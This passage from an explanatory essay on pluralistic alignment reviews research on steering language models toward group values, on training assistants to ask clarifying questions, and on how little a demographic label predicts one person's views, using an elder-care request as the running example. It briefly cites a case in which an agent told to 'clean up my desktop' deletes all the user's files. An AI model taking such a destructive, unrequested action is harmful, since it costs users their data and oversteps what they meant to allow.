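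A single score per answer also doesn't show why people in a group disagree. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that standard DPO fails to match the spread of beliefs in a group. Its method estimates how common each belief is, then learns which answers people with that belief prefer. If 70% of a community believe that children should house their parents, the model also learns which answers the other 30% prefer. In tests on artificial opinions and real film reviews, the method consistently reduced the mismatch.

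### Steering by degrees

People who share a value can differ in how much weight they give it, so Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) ask in *VALUEFLOW* whether a model can express a value at a chosen strength. They prompt it to answer as someone who strongly values something (+2), slightly values it (+1), slightly rejects it (−1) or strongly rejects it (−2).

The result is hard to measure because language-model judges disagree. When several judges rated the same texts directly, 48% of the texts received both positive and negative scores. Kim and colleagues instead had a judge rank each answer among five reference texts of known strength, repeated this three times, and converted the rankings into a score from −10 to 10. Ranking cut the share of texts with conflicting signs to 29%, which still leaves a lot of noise.

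The study steered ten models towards and away from 32 values. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 moved little, especially when asked to reject a value. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 moved moderately, and Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 moved most. Newer versions may behave differently. The effect also varied by value, and conformity hardly moved in either direction. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which the study uses, conformity includes honouring parents and elders, so a community that wants more of it in advice about an ageing mother may find that steering has very little effect.

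Combining values is harder still. Similar values added up roughly as expected, while opposed values traded off. When the researchers combined five values, the one set to +2 dominated, and some values in mild tension with it fell even though they had prompted for more of them. A family that asks for a strong sense of duty and some regard for the carer's freedom might therefore get advice that leaves out that freedom.

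Some methods change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of its prompt. *VALUEFLOW* found that these methods gave limited control. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they can shift a model's cultural values without retraining, but that shifting one dimension of those values consistently shifted another. This coupling may partly reflect real correlations in human values, but it still means that a control labeled "family duty" can change parts of an answer that the user wanted left alone.

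Kim and colleagues also compared giving models a group's name with giving them a profile of the group's values, built from 5% of the survey data. Three models predicted the group's most common answer 51% to 57% of the time with the name alone and 56% to 59% with the profile. For some groupings, such as region and education, two of the three models did better with the name.

### How faithfully models follow a perspective

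A model can change its answer in response to a perspective without representing it well. Wu and Bodhwani propose a test that separates the two. Let P_H be the distribution of answers that people in the group give, P_0 the model's default distribution, P_s its distribution after steering, and D a measure of the distance between two distributions. Steering helps if this is positive:

Δ = D(P_0, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H)

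Suppose 40% of a community would have the mother move in, and the model recommends this 20% of the time by default and 90% of the time after steering. Steering has moved the model in the right direction, but so far that it now caricatures the community. The gap has grown from 20 points to 50, so Δ is −30. Wu and Bodhwani add that good steering should still work when the wording changes and should not change answers to questions on which groups barely differ.

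*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can be steered towards actual communities. It used multiple-choice questions about the norms and views of communities in 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit forums. The best of the 13 models tested answered about 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% for human experts. Online forums are a favourable case for steering, since members choose to join them and leave a large public record.

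Part of the problem may come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had also been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests. Each model received a description and some examples from one source, such as one person's survey answers, and had to give the next answer. In 76 comparisons, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it helped more often than it hurt. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may give models strong expectations that a few examples cannot override, or train them too heavily on tasks with a single right answer.

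The proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a pretrained model and uses data from more than 40 sources in which people or outcomes vary. Each training text contains a description followed by examples in random order, and the model learns only from predicting the answers. The method omits the description in a fifth of cases, so the model must work out the pattern from the examples. On new multiple-choice tasks, accuracy matched the pretrained model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2. The gain over ordinary assistants is modest. Given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, the retrained models correctly predicted further answers 42% to 44% of the time, two to four percentage points more often than the instruction-tuned versions.

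Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* how such a loss can arise. They trained copies of three models to prefer one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable choices, such as a collectivist and an individualist one. The models soon chose that side on nearly every new question. With more training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, including on family questions, which the training had left out.

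The models had mostly lost the ability to tell which answer matched the other perspective. Only a small share of the failures came from models recognizing that answer but refusing to give it. When the researchers trained the worst-affected Llama models to recognize both sides, steering success rose from near zero to over 90% after a few updates, and the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition exercises resembled the steering prompts, which may explain some of the recovery.

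This training was deliberately one-sided, while commercial models learn from a mixture of goals, so the experiment doesn't show how much steerability deployed assistants have lost. But it does suggest that pooled training could hurt minorities twice, because the 40% who want help with the move may not get it by default and may then find it harder to get when they ask.

Dierking and colleagues also suggest letting developers set a target for how often each perspective appears by default. If p is a perspective's share under ordinary training and q is its target, the new share is proportional to p^(1−α) q^α, where a higher α moves the share closer to the target. With shares of 98% and 2%, targets of 60% and 40%, and α = 0.5, the result is about 90% and 10%. This keeps the rarer perspective in use, but the researchers have yet to test whether it preserves steerability. The method also doesn't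 identify which users want that perspective.

### Who sets the perspective

The term "steering" covers three cases: the user chooses the perspective, an organization builds it into an assistant it deploys, or the system assigns it. The cases differ in who wrote the model's instructions, though the instructions themselves can be identical.

Steering is easiest to defend when the user chooses the perspective. A son can write in his settings that ageing parents in his family live with their children, and the assistant will help him plan a parent's bedroom and the care rota. Before he phones his sister, who thinks a nursing home would be a betrayal, he can also ask the assistant how she might see the options. He is well placed to notice if the answer is wrong. But he has to know there is a choice, and people who have only lived with one custom may not think to mention it.

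Suppose a Nigerian community association in London runs an assistant for family carers. Its specification treats care at home as the default, names local day centres, and explains how families usually share the work. Opening this assistant is some evidence of what a user wants, though they may have come only because it is free or speaks Yoruba. A daughter who can no longer cope may need a comparison of nursing homes, which a strict specification would keep from her. Users should therefore be able to see the assistant's perspective and set it aside.

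*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) would define such an assistant by its role instead of its users' identity. A role includes the assistant's obligations, the kinds of evidence it may rely on, and when it should defer to someone else or escalate. The association's adviser would have duties to the mother as well as to the caller, and would refer signs of dementia to a doctor.

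With an assigned perspective, a name or a phrase in Hindi leads the system to answer as though the mother will move in. Nobody has asked for this, and the user may never learn that it happened. Representing the group accurately doesn't solve the problem. If 70% of a group want a parent to move in and the system answers every member accordingly, it misreads the other 30%. The argument that people can write and correct their own specification doesn't apply here, because the system wrote it. Ratto and colleagues hold that choosing a role is a decision about governance, which a system should not simply infer from what a user types. They would require the system to record why it activated a role and whether anyone objected, and would forbid it to infer protected identities unless these are relevant and the user has explicitly provided them.

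### Who decides, and who speaks for a community

Someone has to decide which perspectives a model can be steered toward. The 2024 roadmap concedes that developers may want to exclude some, such as hate speech, and that the selection can be subjective or arbitrary. It calls for models that can align to many attributes "within an acceptable range", but leaves open who sets the range. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that GPO would learn a group's harmful preferences as readily as any others.

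In the care example, one community's text might say that sons decide where their mother lives without consulting her, and another's might say that the eldest daughter should give up her job to provide care. The mother isn't part of the conversation, so there is a good case for a shared limit that protects her say. The daughter's situation is harder, because some women accept this duty willingly and others cannot easily refuse it. Ratto and colleagues suggest that a system need not give harmful or oppressive perspectives an equal voice and can treat them as risks to consider. That still requires judging which perspectives are oppressive.

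Refusing to steer doesn't avoid this judgement, because the default answer also reflects the values of raters whom few users could name. A published list of permitted perspectives at least gives people something to dispute. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the default is neutral, but a weaker one to critics who accept that defaults have values and doubt that a company should decide which religious or political views its customers can select.

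People with standing in a community, such as clergy or the officers of an association, are likely to be the ones who write its specification. Ratto and colleagues draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who held that some positions in any field carry more authority than others to define what is legitimate. A daughter-in-law who does most of the caring may have little say in a specification about family caregiving.

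Surveying members instead of asking their leaders would help, provided the results are broken down by subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani show why with a hypothetical example that fits the care request. Suppose half of a community is old and half is young, and 80% of the old and 20% of the young want parents to move in. A model that reverses these figures matches the community's overall 50/50 split but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each half. Smaller subgroups reveal more of these errors, but each has fewer respondents, so the estimates are less certain.

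Ratto and colleagues also propose building disagreement into the steering. Several model instances would each take a role, exchange claims and evidence, and pass unresolved conflicts to a person, leaving a record that others could inspect. The researchers have not yet built or tested this system, and a model that plays the daughter-in-law may invent objections for her and miss her real ones. Letting her override the community's perspective in her own conversations is simpler, and it works even if the association never revises its text.

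## The case for asking the user

A daughter-in-law can set aside her community's perspective only if she knows the assistant has adopted it. An assistant that asks before it answers doesn't depend on her knowing this. It might ask where the family thinks her mother-in-law could live, and if she says they are looking for a nursing home, it can compare nursing homes.

A user's reply to a question is evidence about her and about this request, while cues, history and group membership only support guesses. A request in Yoruba, for example, shows what language she speaks, but not who in her family looks after whom. Even a perfect survey of her community gives only the odds that she shares its views. Asking gives every user the same chance to say what they want. It also means the system doesn't need to work out which community she belongs to, so it has no group traits to misapply.

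Unlike P-DPO, asking works from the first message. It also works when a user's wishes change. A son who wanted his mother to move in last year may now be exhausted, and his old ratings would mislead the model. The best default satisfies only the majority, but one good question could in principle satisfy everyone who replies to it.

People can refuse to answer a question, and if they answer, they know what they have disclosed. This may partly explain why PRISM-X participants found it more acceptable to state their wishes than to have a system infer them. But people may not know what else their answer reveals. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* that a small amount of information about a person can sometimes predict a wider range of traits. The answer "She'll live with us" may also hint at the user's religion, income or country. The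 user can't tell from the exchange whether the system has drawn such a conclusion.

### How developers get a model to ask

The simplest way is to instruct it to. Li, Tamkin and colleagues call their version generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model receives a description of the task and the conversation so far, and must write the next question. When the questions are over, the model makes its predictions with the whole exchange in its prompt. The researchers tried three kinds of question, which for the care request could look like this:

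- An example to judge: "Suppose your mother takes the downstairs bedroom and your two brothers share the evenings. Would that suit your family?"
- A yes-or-no question: "Do you expect her to live with a relative?"
- An open question: "What matters most to your family in choosing where she lives?"

An ideal questioner would keep this sum as small as possible, averaged over users:

α C + β A

C is the time and effort the user spends replying. A is the gap between the model's later choices and those the user would have made. The weights α and β set how much each matters. GATE lets the language model choose what to ask without calculating the sum. This makes it easy to apply to a new subject, but doesn't guarantee that a question is worth the user's effort.

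Such instructions may have to overcome a habit that preference training created. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models seldom ask because raters compare single replies. A rater who sees a complete answer beside a question cannot tell what the question would have led to. Suppose that 60% of raters want a comparison of care options and 40% want help with the move. If one reply gives the comparison and the other asks a clarifying question, the 60% will pick the comparison. A model trained on the pooled data then learns not to ask, although the question would have led to the right answer for everyone.

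Their remedy is to judge a question by the answer that follows it:

1. A model produces direct answers and clarifying questions for the same request.
2. A simulated user represents each reading of the request that human annotators have recorded, and replies to each question accordingly.
3. The model answers again, this time with the reply in view.
4. A question's score is the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they expected. A direct answer's score is the share for whom it was already right.
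5. Preference training then favours whatever scored higher. In a tie, the direct answer wins.

If annotators have recorded two readings of the care request, a comparison of options scores 1/2, and a question that separates the readings can score 1. When a request has only one reading, a direct answer can also score 1, and the model learns from this tie to answer at once. Each reading counts once, however few people hold it, so the method protects minorities better than pooled ratings do. For the same reason, it could lead a model to ask about readings that hardly anyone has.

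Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with training on single replies, it improved F1 by 4% to 5%. F1 combines the share of expected answers a system gives with the share of its answers that are right. The method also improved the models' decisions about when to ask by about 3%. These gains are modest, and they are weak evidence about family advice because the tests used short factual questions with GPT-4 playing the users.

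Some requests need several questions in a sensible order. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train a model to ask them by taking a complete user profile apart. The idea comes from image generators that learn to restore pictures from added noise. One example profile describes a film viewer who likes action and comedy, silly humour and the director Steven Spielberg, and has little interest in animated musical dramas. A language model sorts these facts from general to specific and writes questions that would reveal them. The method then deletes the answers one at a time, starting with the most specific. In the example, it removes the animated musicals first, then the directors, the humour and finally the genres, which leaves the profile empty.

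Let J be the full profile, Q_0 to Q_(n−1) the questions from general to specific, and T_i the information that answers Q_i. The partial profile at step t is

J_t = J without T_t, T_(t+1), …, T_(n−1)

The model receives the user's profile, J_t, and learns to produce a question, Q_t. It learns to ask about genres when the profile is empty and about musicals when it is nearly complete. For a carer, the same procedure should teach the model to ask where the mother might live before asking which brother has a spare room.

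In the test, the trained model began with an empty profile and asked up to ten questions to fill it in. A second model simulated the user, answering from the full profile. ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of the rebuilt profile overlaps with the original, rose from 0.40 without training to 0.68 with it. No real users took part. A language model had written the profiles from people's film ratings, and the researchers had trained the simulated user on data from the same procedure. The training also gives the model equal credit for recovering any fact in the profile, even one that wouldn't change the recommendation. A real user, such as a tired carer, might not be willing to answer ten questions.

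### Developers' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." A guideline is a default that users can change. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that each policy has an authority level and that a user's request generally takes priority over policies that rank below it. Someone who wants an immediate answer can therefore tell the model not to ask.

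The October 2025 version returns to the subject in a passage about the risks of models that carry out tasks. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, the document says, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026. The summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions false premises and conversations with teenagers but not clarifying questions, though it also refers to a few small, unlisted changes.

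Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* defines helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than "naive instruction-following". Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, partly because a model may learn the wrong lesson from a rule. The constitution's example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, which could teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Similarly, a rule to always ask the user might produce an assistant that asks in order to shift responsibility to them.

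"When appropriate" and "good judgement" both leave the decision to the model, so these documents don't settle whether an assistant should ask the carer anything. Both companies also present them as aims. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's document a "north star", and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution.

### How often models ask

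*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) tested 25 models on several behaviours that support people's control over their own lives, including asking clarifying questions. The test for clarifying questions used simulated requests that left out crucial information. Another language model graded each reply out of 10, taking off 4 points, for example, if the questions missed the most important unknown. Across all the behaviours, the models' support was low to moderate and differed widely between developers, and more capable models did not consistently do better. A model can ask a question and still lose points for asking the wrong one, so the scores for clarifying questions don't measure how often models ask.

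Accounts differ on how often assistants ask users for clarification. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write that assistants increasingly ask, citing documentation for OpenAI's deep research tool and Anthropic's software for building agents. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) write that clarifying behaviour is still rare in practice. Both could be right if tools that carry out long tasks ask more often than ordinary chat does, but neither paper measured this.

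A model also has to recognize that something is missing, and the wording of a request may not reveal it. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure from coloured blocks. The builders' questions were mostly about the goal, such as which way a row of blocks should face, and had little to do with ambiguous words. The language models tested also asked reasonable questions of this kind. Similarly, every word in the care request, "My mother can no longer live alone", is clear, so a system that looks for ambiguous language would find nothing to ask about.

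### Whether replies improve the result

The GATE experiment gives the most direct evidence from real people. Li, Tamkin and colleagues gave 388 participants up to five minutes each to convey their preferences, either by answering a model's questions or by another method, such as writing a short description. GPT-4 then predicted each participant's decisions in one of three areas: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. The researchers scored GPT-4 by the probability it assigned to each participant's actual decisions.

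Predictions were generally better with questions than with no information, although for email addresses only the example-based questions improved them significantly. The comparison with participants' own descriptions matters more in practice because custom instructions require users to write similar descriptions. Questions did better than descriptions in six out of ten comparisons, and in seven out of ten when the score also accounted for speed. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three areas, but the moral test was too small to establish a significant difference. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

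These results support asking, but not for every request. People disagreed a good deal about the test items. The average entropy was 0.77 bits, about the same as for a 77 to 23 split. Asking reveals less when nearly everyone wants the same thing. The experiment also measured how well a model from 2023 could predict people's choices, not whether they received better advice.

### Users who feel understood check less

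Answering questions may also change how carefully people read what follows. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people. Half received answers directly, and half first answered two clarifying questions. Each person made three of six everyday decisions, such as renting a flat, buying a car or planning a trip to New York.

Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. For the installation part of a task about buying a smart lock, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could prefer to fit it themselves or have someone do it. The researchers prepared the paragraphs of every answer in advance to control the errors. Each participant saw one correct answer and two that each broke a single requirement. The flawed paragraphs still respected participants' choices, so someone who wanted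 to fit the lock themselves might get a model suited to self-installation that took two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | Direct answer | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed paragraphs accepted unchanged | 57% | 66% (not significant) |
| Flaw named in a written request | 38% | 30% (not significant) |
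| Mean time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions made participants feel better understood and more satisfied, and the share of answers they wanted to change because of a personal preference fell from 19% to 11%. Participants also found that the questions were useful and took little effort.

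When participants were asked questions, acceptance rose by 13 percentage points for flawed answers and by 15 for correct ones, so the gap between them hardly changed. The questions seem to have made people readier to accept answers in general, without making them clearly worse at telling good answers from bad. Part of this readiness was reasonable, because participants who received direct answers got paragraphs based on randomly chosen preferences, so they had more reason to request changes unrelated to the error. Acceptance of the flawed paragraph alone is a better measure of whether people missed the error, and the difference on that measure was not significant.

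A comparison within the group that answered questions gives clearer evidence of weaker checking. When the error lay in a part that a question had covered, these participants accepted the whole answer in 60% of cases and named the error in 23%. When it lay elsewhere, the figures were 43% and 37%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed part of a decision and seen their choice reflected in the answer, they treat that part as settled. Seeing their choice reflected might be enough, even without the discussion. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because paragraphs on parts that no question had covered followed a random preference.

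A daughter who has told the assistant that her mother will move in could make the same mistake. She may check whether the plan follows her choice and miss that it schedules three weeks of building work, even though her mother leaves hospital on Friday.

Participants may have reviewed answers faster partly because they had already thought about some of the options. Review times also fell for correct answers, from 75.5 to 53.3 seconds, so errors don't explain the drop. The artificial setting could have biased the results in either direction. Participants had nothing personal at stake, which may have made them careless, but most said they usually check details when working with AI, and the requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer. Other kinds of errors may be harder to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual mistake.

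Trust ratings did not change significantly, so a developer who monitored only trust and satisfaction would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in checking. Zheng and colleagues propose that the system itself more thoroughly check the parts it has asked about and show users which requirements it has verified.

### People who leave, and people who don't know

Two well-chosen questions were little trouble for these participants, but some users don't want to be asked any. Sturgeon and colleagues note that an experienced user may know that a request is ambiguous and still prefer the best available guess. That user can correct a wrong guess in the next message, which takes about as much work as answering a question.

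Some users may leave when the assistant asks a question, and paid experiments are poorly suited to measuring how many. Zheng and colleagues paid people £3 for a session that typically took 17 minutes, and Li, Tamkin and colleagues paid about $12 an hour. A carer typing a request in a hospital corridor has no such reason to stay. Suppose that 100 people ask about their mothers, 60 wanting a comparison of care options and 40 wanting help with the move, and that one in ten of each group leaves when asked a question. If everyone else replies and gets the right answer, 36 people gain compared with a default that always gives the comparison, and six lose an answer they would have had. Whether asking is better overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If people who write slowly or in a second language leave more often, more of the losses will fall on users whom default answers may already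 serve less well. Yes-or-no questions should reduce this problem because they need less typing.

A user's answer can also be wrong. In the GATE experiment, one participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, and later accepted one that ended in .edu. GPT-4's predictions about email addresses were slightly worse with the participants' own descriptions than with no information, though this may have been chance. Holter and colleagues argue that people may discover what they mean only after seeing their words applied. A person who wants "original" essays might mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unexpected structure. If they haven't decided which, they have no settled preference for a question to uncover.

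The care request often involves this kind of uncertainty. A son may say he wants his mother "close" and realize he meant on the same street only when he reads a plan for sharing the bathroom. An example will help him more than an abstract question about his values. People building with blocks did something similar when they placed a few and asked, "like that?" The language models in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* never did this. An assistant could sketch two short arrangements and let the son react to them. If he still doesn't know, it should describe the reasonable options without pressing him to choose.

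### Questions that already contain an assumption

The model that writes a question has usually had the same preference training as the model that writes the default answer, so a question can contain the misreading it is supposed to prevent. This would be a bad reply to the care request:

"What is your monthly budget for assisted living, and would your mother prefer a private or a shared room?"

Both parts would help someone who has already chosen assisted living. A user who expects the mother to move in has no suitable way to answer, and may conclude that her family's plan is unusual or irresponsible. The question "What boundaries have you set with your family?" has the same fault, because it treats closeness as a problem before the user has complained about it.

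"Are you thinking of having her live with you, or would you like to compare other places?" is better because it separates the two main readings in one short sentence. But it overlooks help in the mother's own home and the possibility that she could live with another of her children. It also makes every arrangement outside the user's home an "other" place. A good question would be:

"Does your family already have an idea of where she might live, for example in her own home with help, with a relative, or somewhere with staff? If you haven't decided, I can go through the options. It would also help to know what she wants."

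This question is longer, but it asks about the decision that most affects the advice. It presents its options as examples, so a user can add another. It includes the mother, who isn't part of the conversation, and it doesn't assume that the user will provide the care or that the family has decided.

Good wording cannot completely remove a question's influence. Holter and colleagues describe a tension between helping people work out what matters and steering them towards the features the system happens to mention. Early or prominent topics can also crowd out the rest. If the assistant asks first about cost, the user may judge every arrangement by its price. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested for such an influence by comparing the later judgements of people who had answered a model's questions with those of people who had written their own descriptions, and found no shift. This is somewhat reassuring,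 but each group had only 20 to 30 people and nobody had slanted the questions on purpose, so the comparison could have missed a small effect.

Training on later turns offers a partial safeguard. Zhang and colleagues have the simulator decline to reply when a question gives the simulated user no way to express their reading, and they count that as a failure. A question about assisted-living budgets would lose points for every recorded reading it leaves out. But the penalty depends on who supplied those readings, so if no annotator thought of the mother moving in, a question that offers only nursing homes could still get a perfect score.

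## What a group label tells a model about one person

An assistant that answers without asking questions has to assume something about the user, and often it knows only a label such as a country, an age or a religion. How much it can infer from that label depends on how much the groups differ from each other and how much people differ within each group.

Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they expect ageing parents to live with their children. Two groups of equal size have average ratings of 6 and 4, with a standard deviation of 2 within each. If a model has no information about a user, its best guess is 5. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between its guesses and people's ratings, is 5. Differences within the groups contribute 4 of this, and the distance of each group's average from 5 contributes the other 1. Given the user's group, the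 model can guess 6 or 4, which lowers the mean squared error to 4. In points on the scale, its typical error falls from about 2.24 to 2.

The label looks more useful if the assistant only has to choose between two answers. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 31% of the group that averages 6 give a rating below 5, the midpoint between the two groups' averages. An assistant that helps everyone in this group plan a move, and sends everyone in the other group a comparison of care options, therefore misreads about 31% of each group. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer misreads 50% of all users.

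### How personal evidence displaces the label

With nothing else to go on, the group average is a reasonable starting point. Once the user has said something relevant, the best estimate of her rating is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (average of her own answers) + (1 − w) × (group average)

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Here n is the number of answers she has given, and τ² is the variance of people's settled views within the group. The noise in a single answer, which has variance σ², is how far the answer strays from her settled view because of her mood, the wording or a careless reading. If the two variances are equal, w = n/(n + 1). One answer then gets half the weight in the estimate, two answers together get two thirds, and four get 80%.

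If a user belongs to the group that averages 6 and her two answers average 3, the estimate for her is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4. Her two answers have moved the estimate from one side of the midpoint to the other. The next table gives the mean squared error that remains when both variances are 4.

| Answers from the user | Error without the label | Error with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
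| 1 | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Knowing a user's group lowers the error by 1 before she has said anything, but by only 0.1 after she has given two answers. As long as her answers are good evidence, a system that has them therefore gains very little from also knowing her group.

People rarely tell an assistant exactly what it needs to know. A remark about divorce is some evidence of a person's view of family duty, but weaker evidence than a remark about her mother would be. If the noise variance of such answers is eight times the variance within the group, the user has to give 16 of them before they get two thirds of the weight in the estimate. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked 84 people several questions each about a single topic. Answers were fairly consistent on women's rights and income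 inequality, but less so on euthanasia and religious freedom. Some of this inconsistency is reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia wrong and still want it to be legal, but it makes each answer weaker evidence for an assistant trying to predict the next.

The formula also gives the label more weight when members of a group largely agree. If τ² is a quarter of σ², two answers from a person get only a third of the weight in the estimate. A widely shared custom such as *taarof* comes close to this case, because a model that knows someone grew up in Iran can infer a lot about how they expect a taxi driver to behave.

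### How much people differ within countries and groups

In the worked example, the label accounts for a fifth of the variation in ratings. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, found about the same split in real data. They combined 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as individualism, and estimated that about 80% of the variation in values lies within countries. They conclude that country is often a poor stand-in for culture, and that it may make more sense to talk about the cultures of professions or social classes.

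Group labels explain even less of the variation in answers to single survey questions. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's data in which country explained only 1% to 7% of the variation. In *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (2015), Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg used surveys of values in 76 countries and found that differences between a country's ethnic groups made up about 1% to 2% of the variation. Differences between countries made up about five times as much. In *The Cultural Divide* (2018), Desmet and Wacziarg divided people in the United States in 11 ways, including by education, income, religion, race, gender and party. Differences between groups accounted for about 1% to 3% of the variation.

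Noise makes these shares look smaller than they are, because careless answers add to the variation within each group. In the worked example, adding noise with a variance of 4 to every rating would lower the label's share from 20% (1 in 5) to 11% (1 in 9) without changing anyone's settled view. Correcting for noise adds little to the smallest shares. If half of the variation within ethnic groups were noise, removing it would raise a share of 2% to about 4%.

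A small share can also go with a difference that would look large in an opinion poll. Desmet and Wacziarg start from heterogeneity, H, the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers. The share that lies between groups is

F_ST = 1 − H_within / H_total

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group want a parent to move in with them. Across both groups the split is even, so H_total is 0.5. Within each group, H is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48, so F_ST is 0.04. Even a gap of 20 percentage points therefore accounts for only 4% of the variation. For two equal groups and an evenly split question, gaps of about 10 to 17 points account for 1% to 3% of the variation.

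Ethnicity can be a statistically significant predictor of survey answers and still be of little use in predicting one person's views. Desmet and colleagues found that it was significant on 43% of questions, when chance alone would produce 5%. The figure was 67% in South Asia and 17% in Latin America. With about 1,500 respondents per country, a survey can detect differences that are much too small to identify an individual's view.

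Averages over hundreds of questions hide the few on which a label is informative, and questions about caring for parents may be among them. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three large surveys, the broadest covering 67 countries, and found that countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for a culture shared within a country. Since conformity includes honouring parents, a country label is probably more informative for the care request than for most others.

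How much can be inferred about a person from a label also changes over time. Using American data through 2018, Desmet and Wacziarg (2021) found that divides by religion and political orientation had been growing.

### Do profiles make models stereotype?

A model may use a label well or badly, whatever the label is worth. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, argue that models given a demographic profile become more accurate on average by erasing what is distinctive about individuals. They took 1,000 real respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 subjects. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions:

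- with no information about the person;
- with a profile giving age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status;
- with a conversation of up to five turns, about a career or an investment, in place of the profile.

To measure accuracy, the researchers correlated a model's 55 answers for each person with that person's own answers, then averaged the result over all 1,000 people. They also calculated a homogenization rate, the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer than the person's real answers to the median answers of the person's group (the group centroid). They averaged this rate over the six attributes in the profile.

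| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career / investment conversation | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
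| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Profiles improved accuracy in five of the seven models. The gain was large for the two models that were least accurate without a profile and small for GPT-5.1, which went from 0.584 to 0.613. With no information about the person, a model gives everyone the same answers, so GPT-5.1's 0.584 comes entirely from patterns most people share.

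GPT-5.1's homogenization rate with a profile was 80.8%, compared with a human baseline of about 50%. Zhong and colleagues take the excess as evidence of stereotyping. Their baseline is how often another member of the group was closer to the centroid than the person was, which by symmetry has to be about half the time. A model that answered as a randomly chosen member of the person's group would also score about 50%.

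A model that answered like a random member of the group would serve users badly. In the worked example, guessing 6 for everyone in the group that averages 6 gives a mean squared error of 4. Guessing the rating of a random member gives an error of 8, because the guess varies as much as the people do. That is worse than ignoring the label and guessing 5 for everyone. When an assistant has only the label, its advice to one person should therefore stay near the group average. A model that always did this would have a homogenization rate close to 100%.

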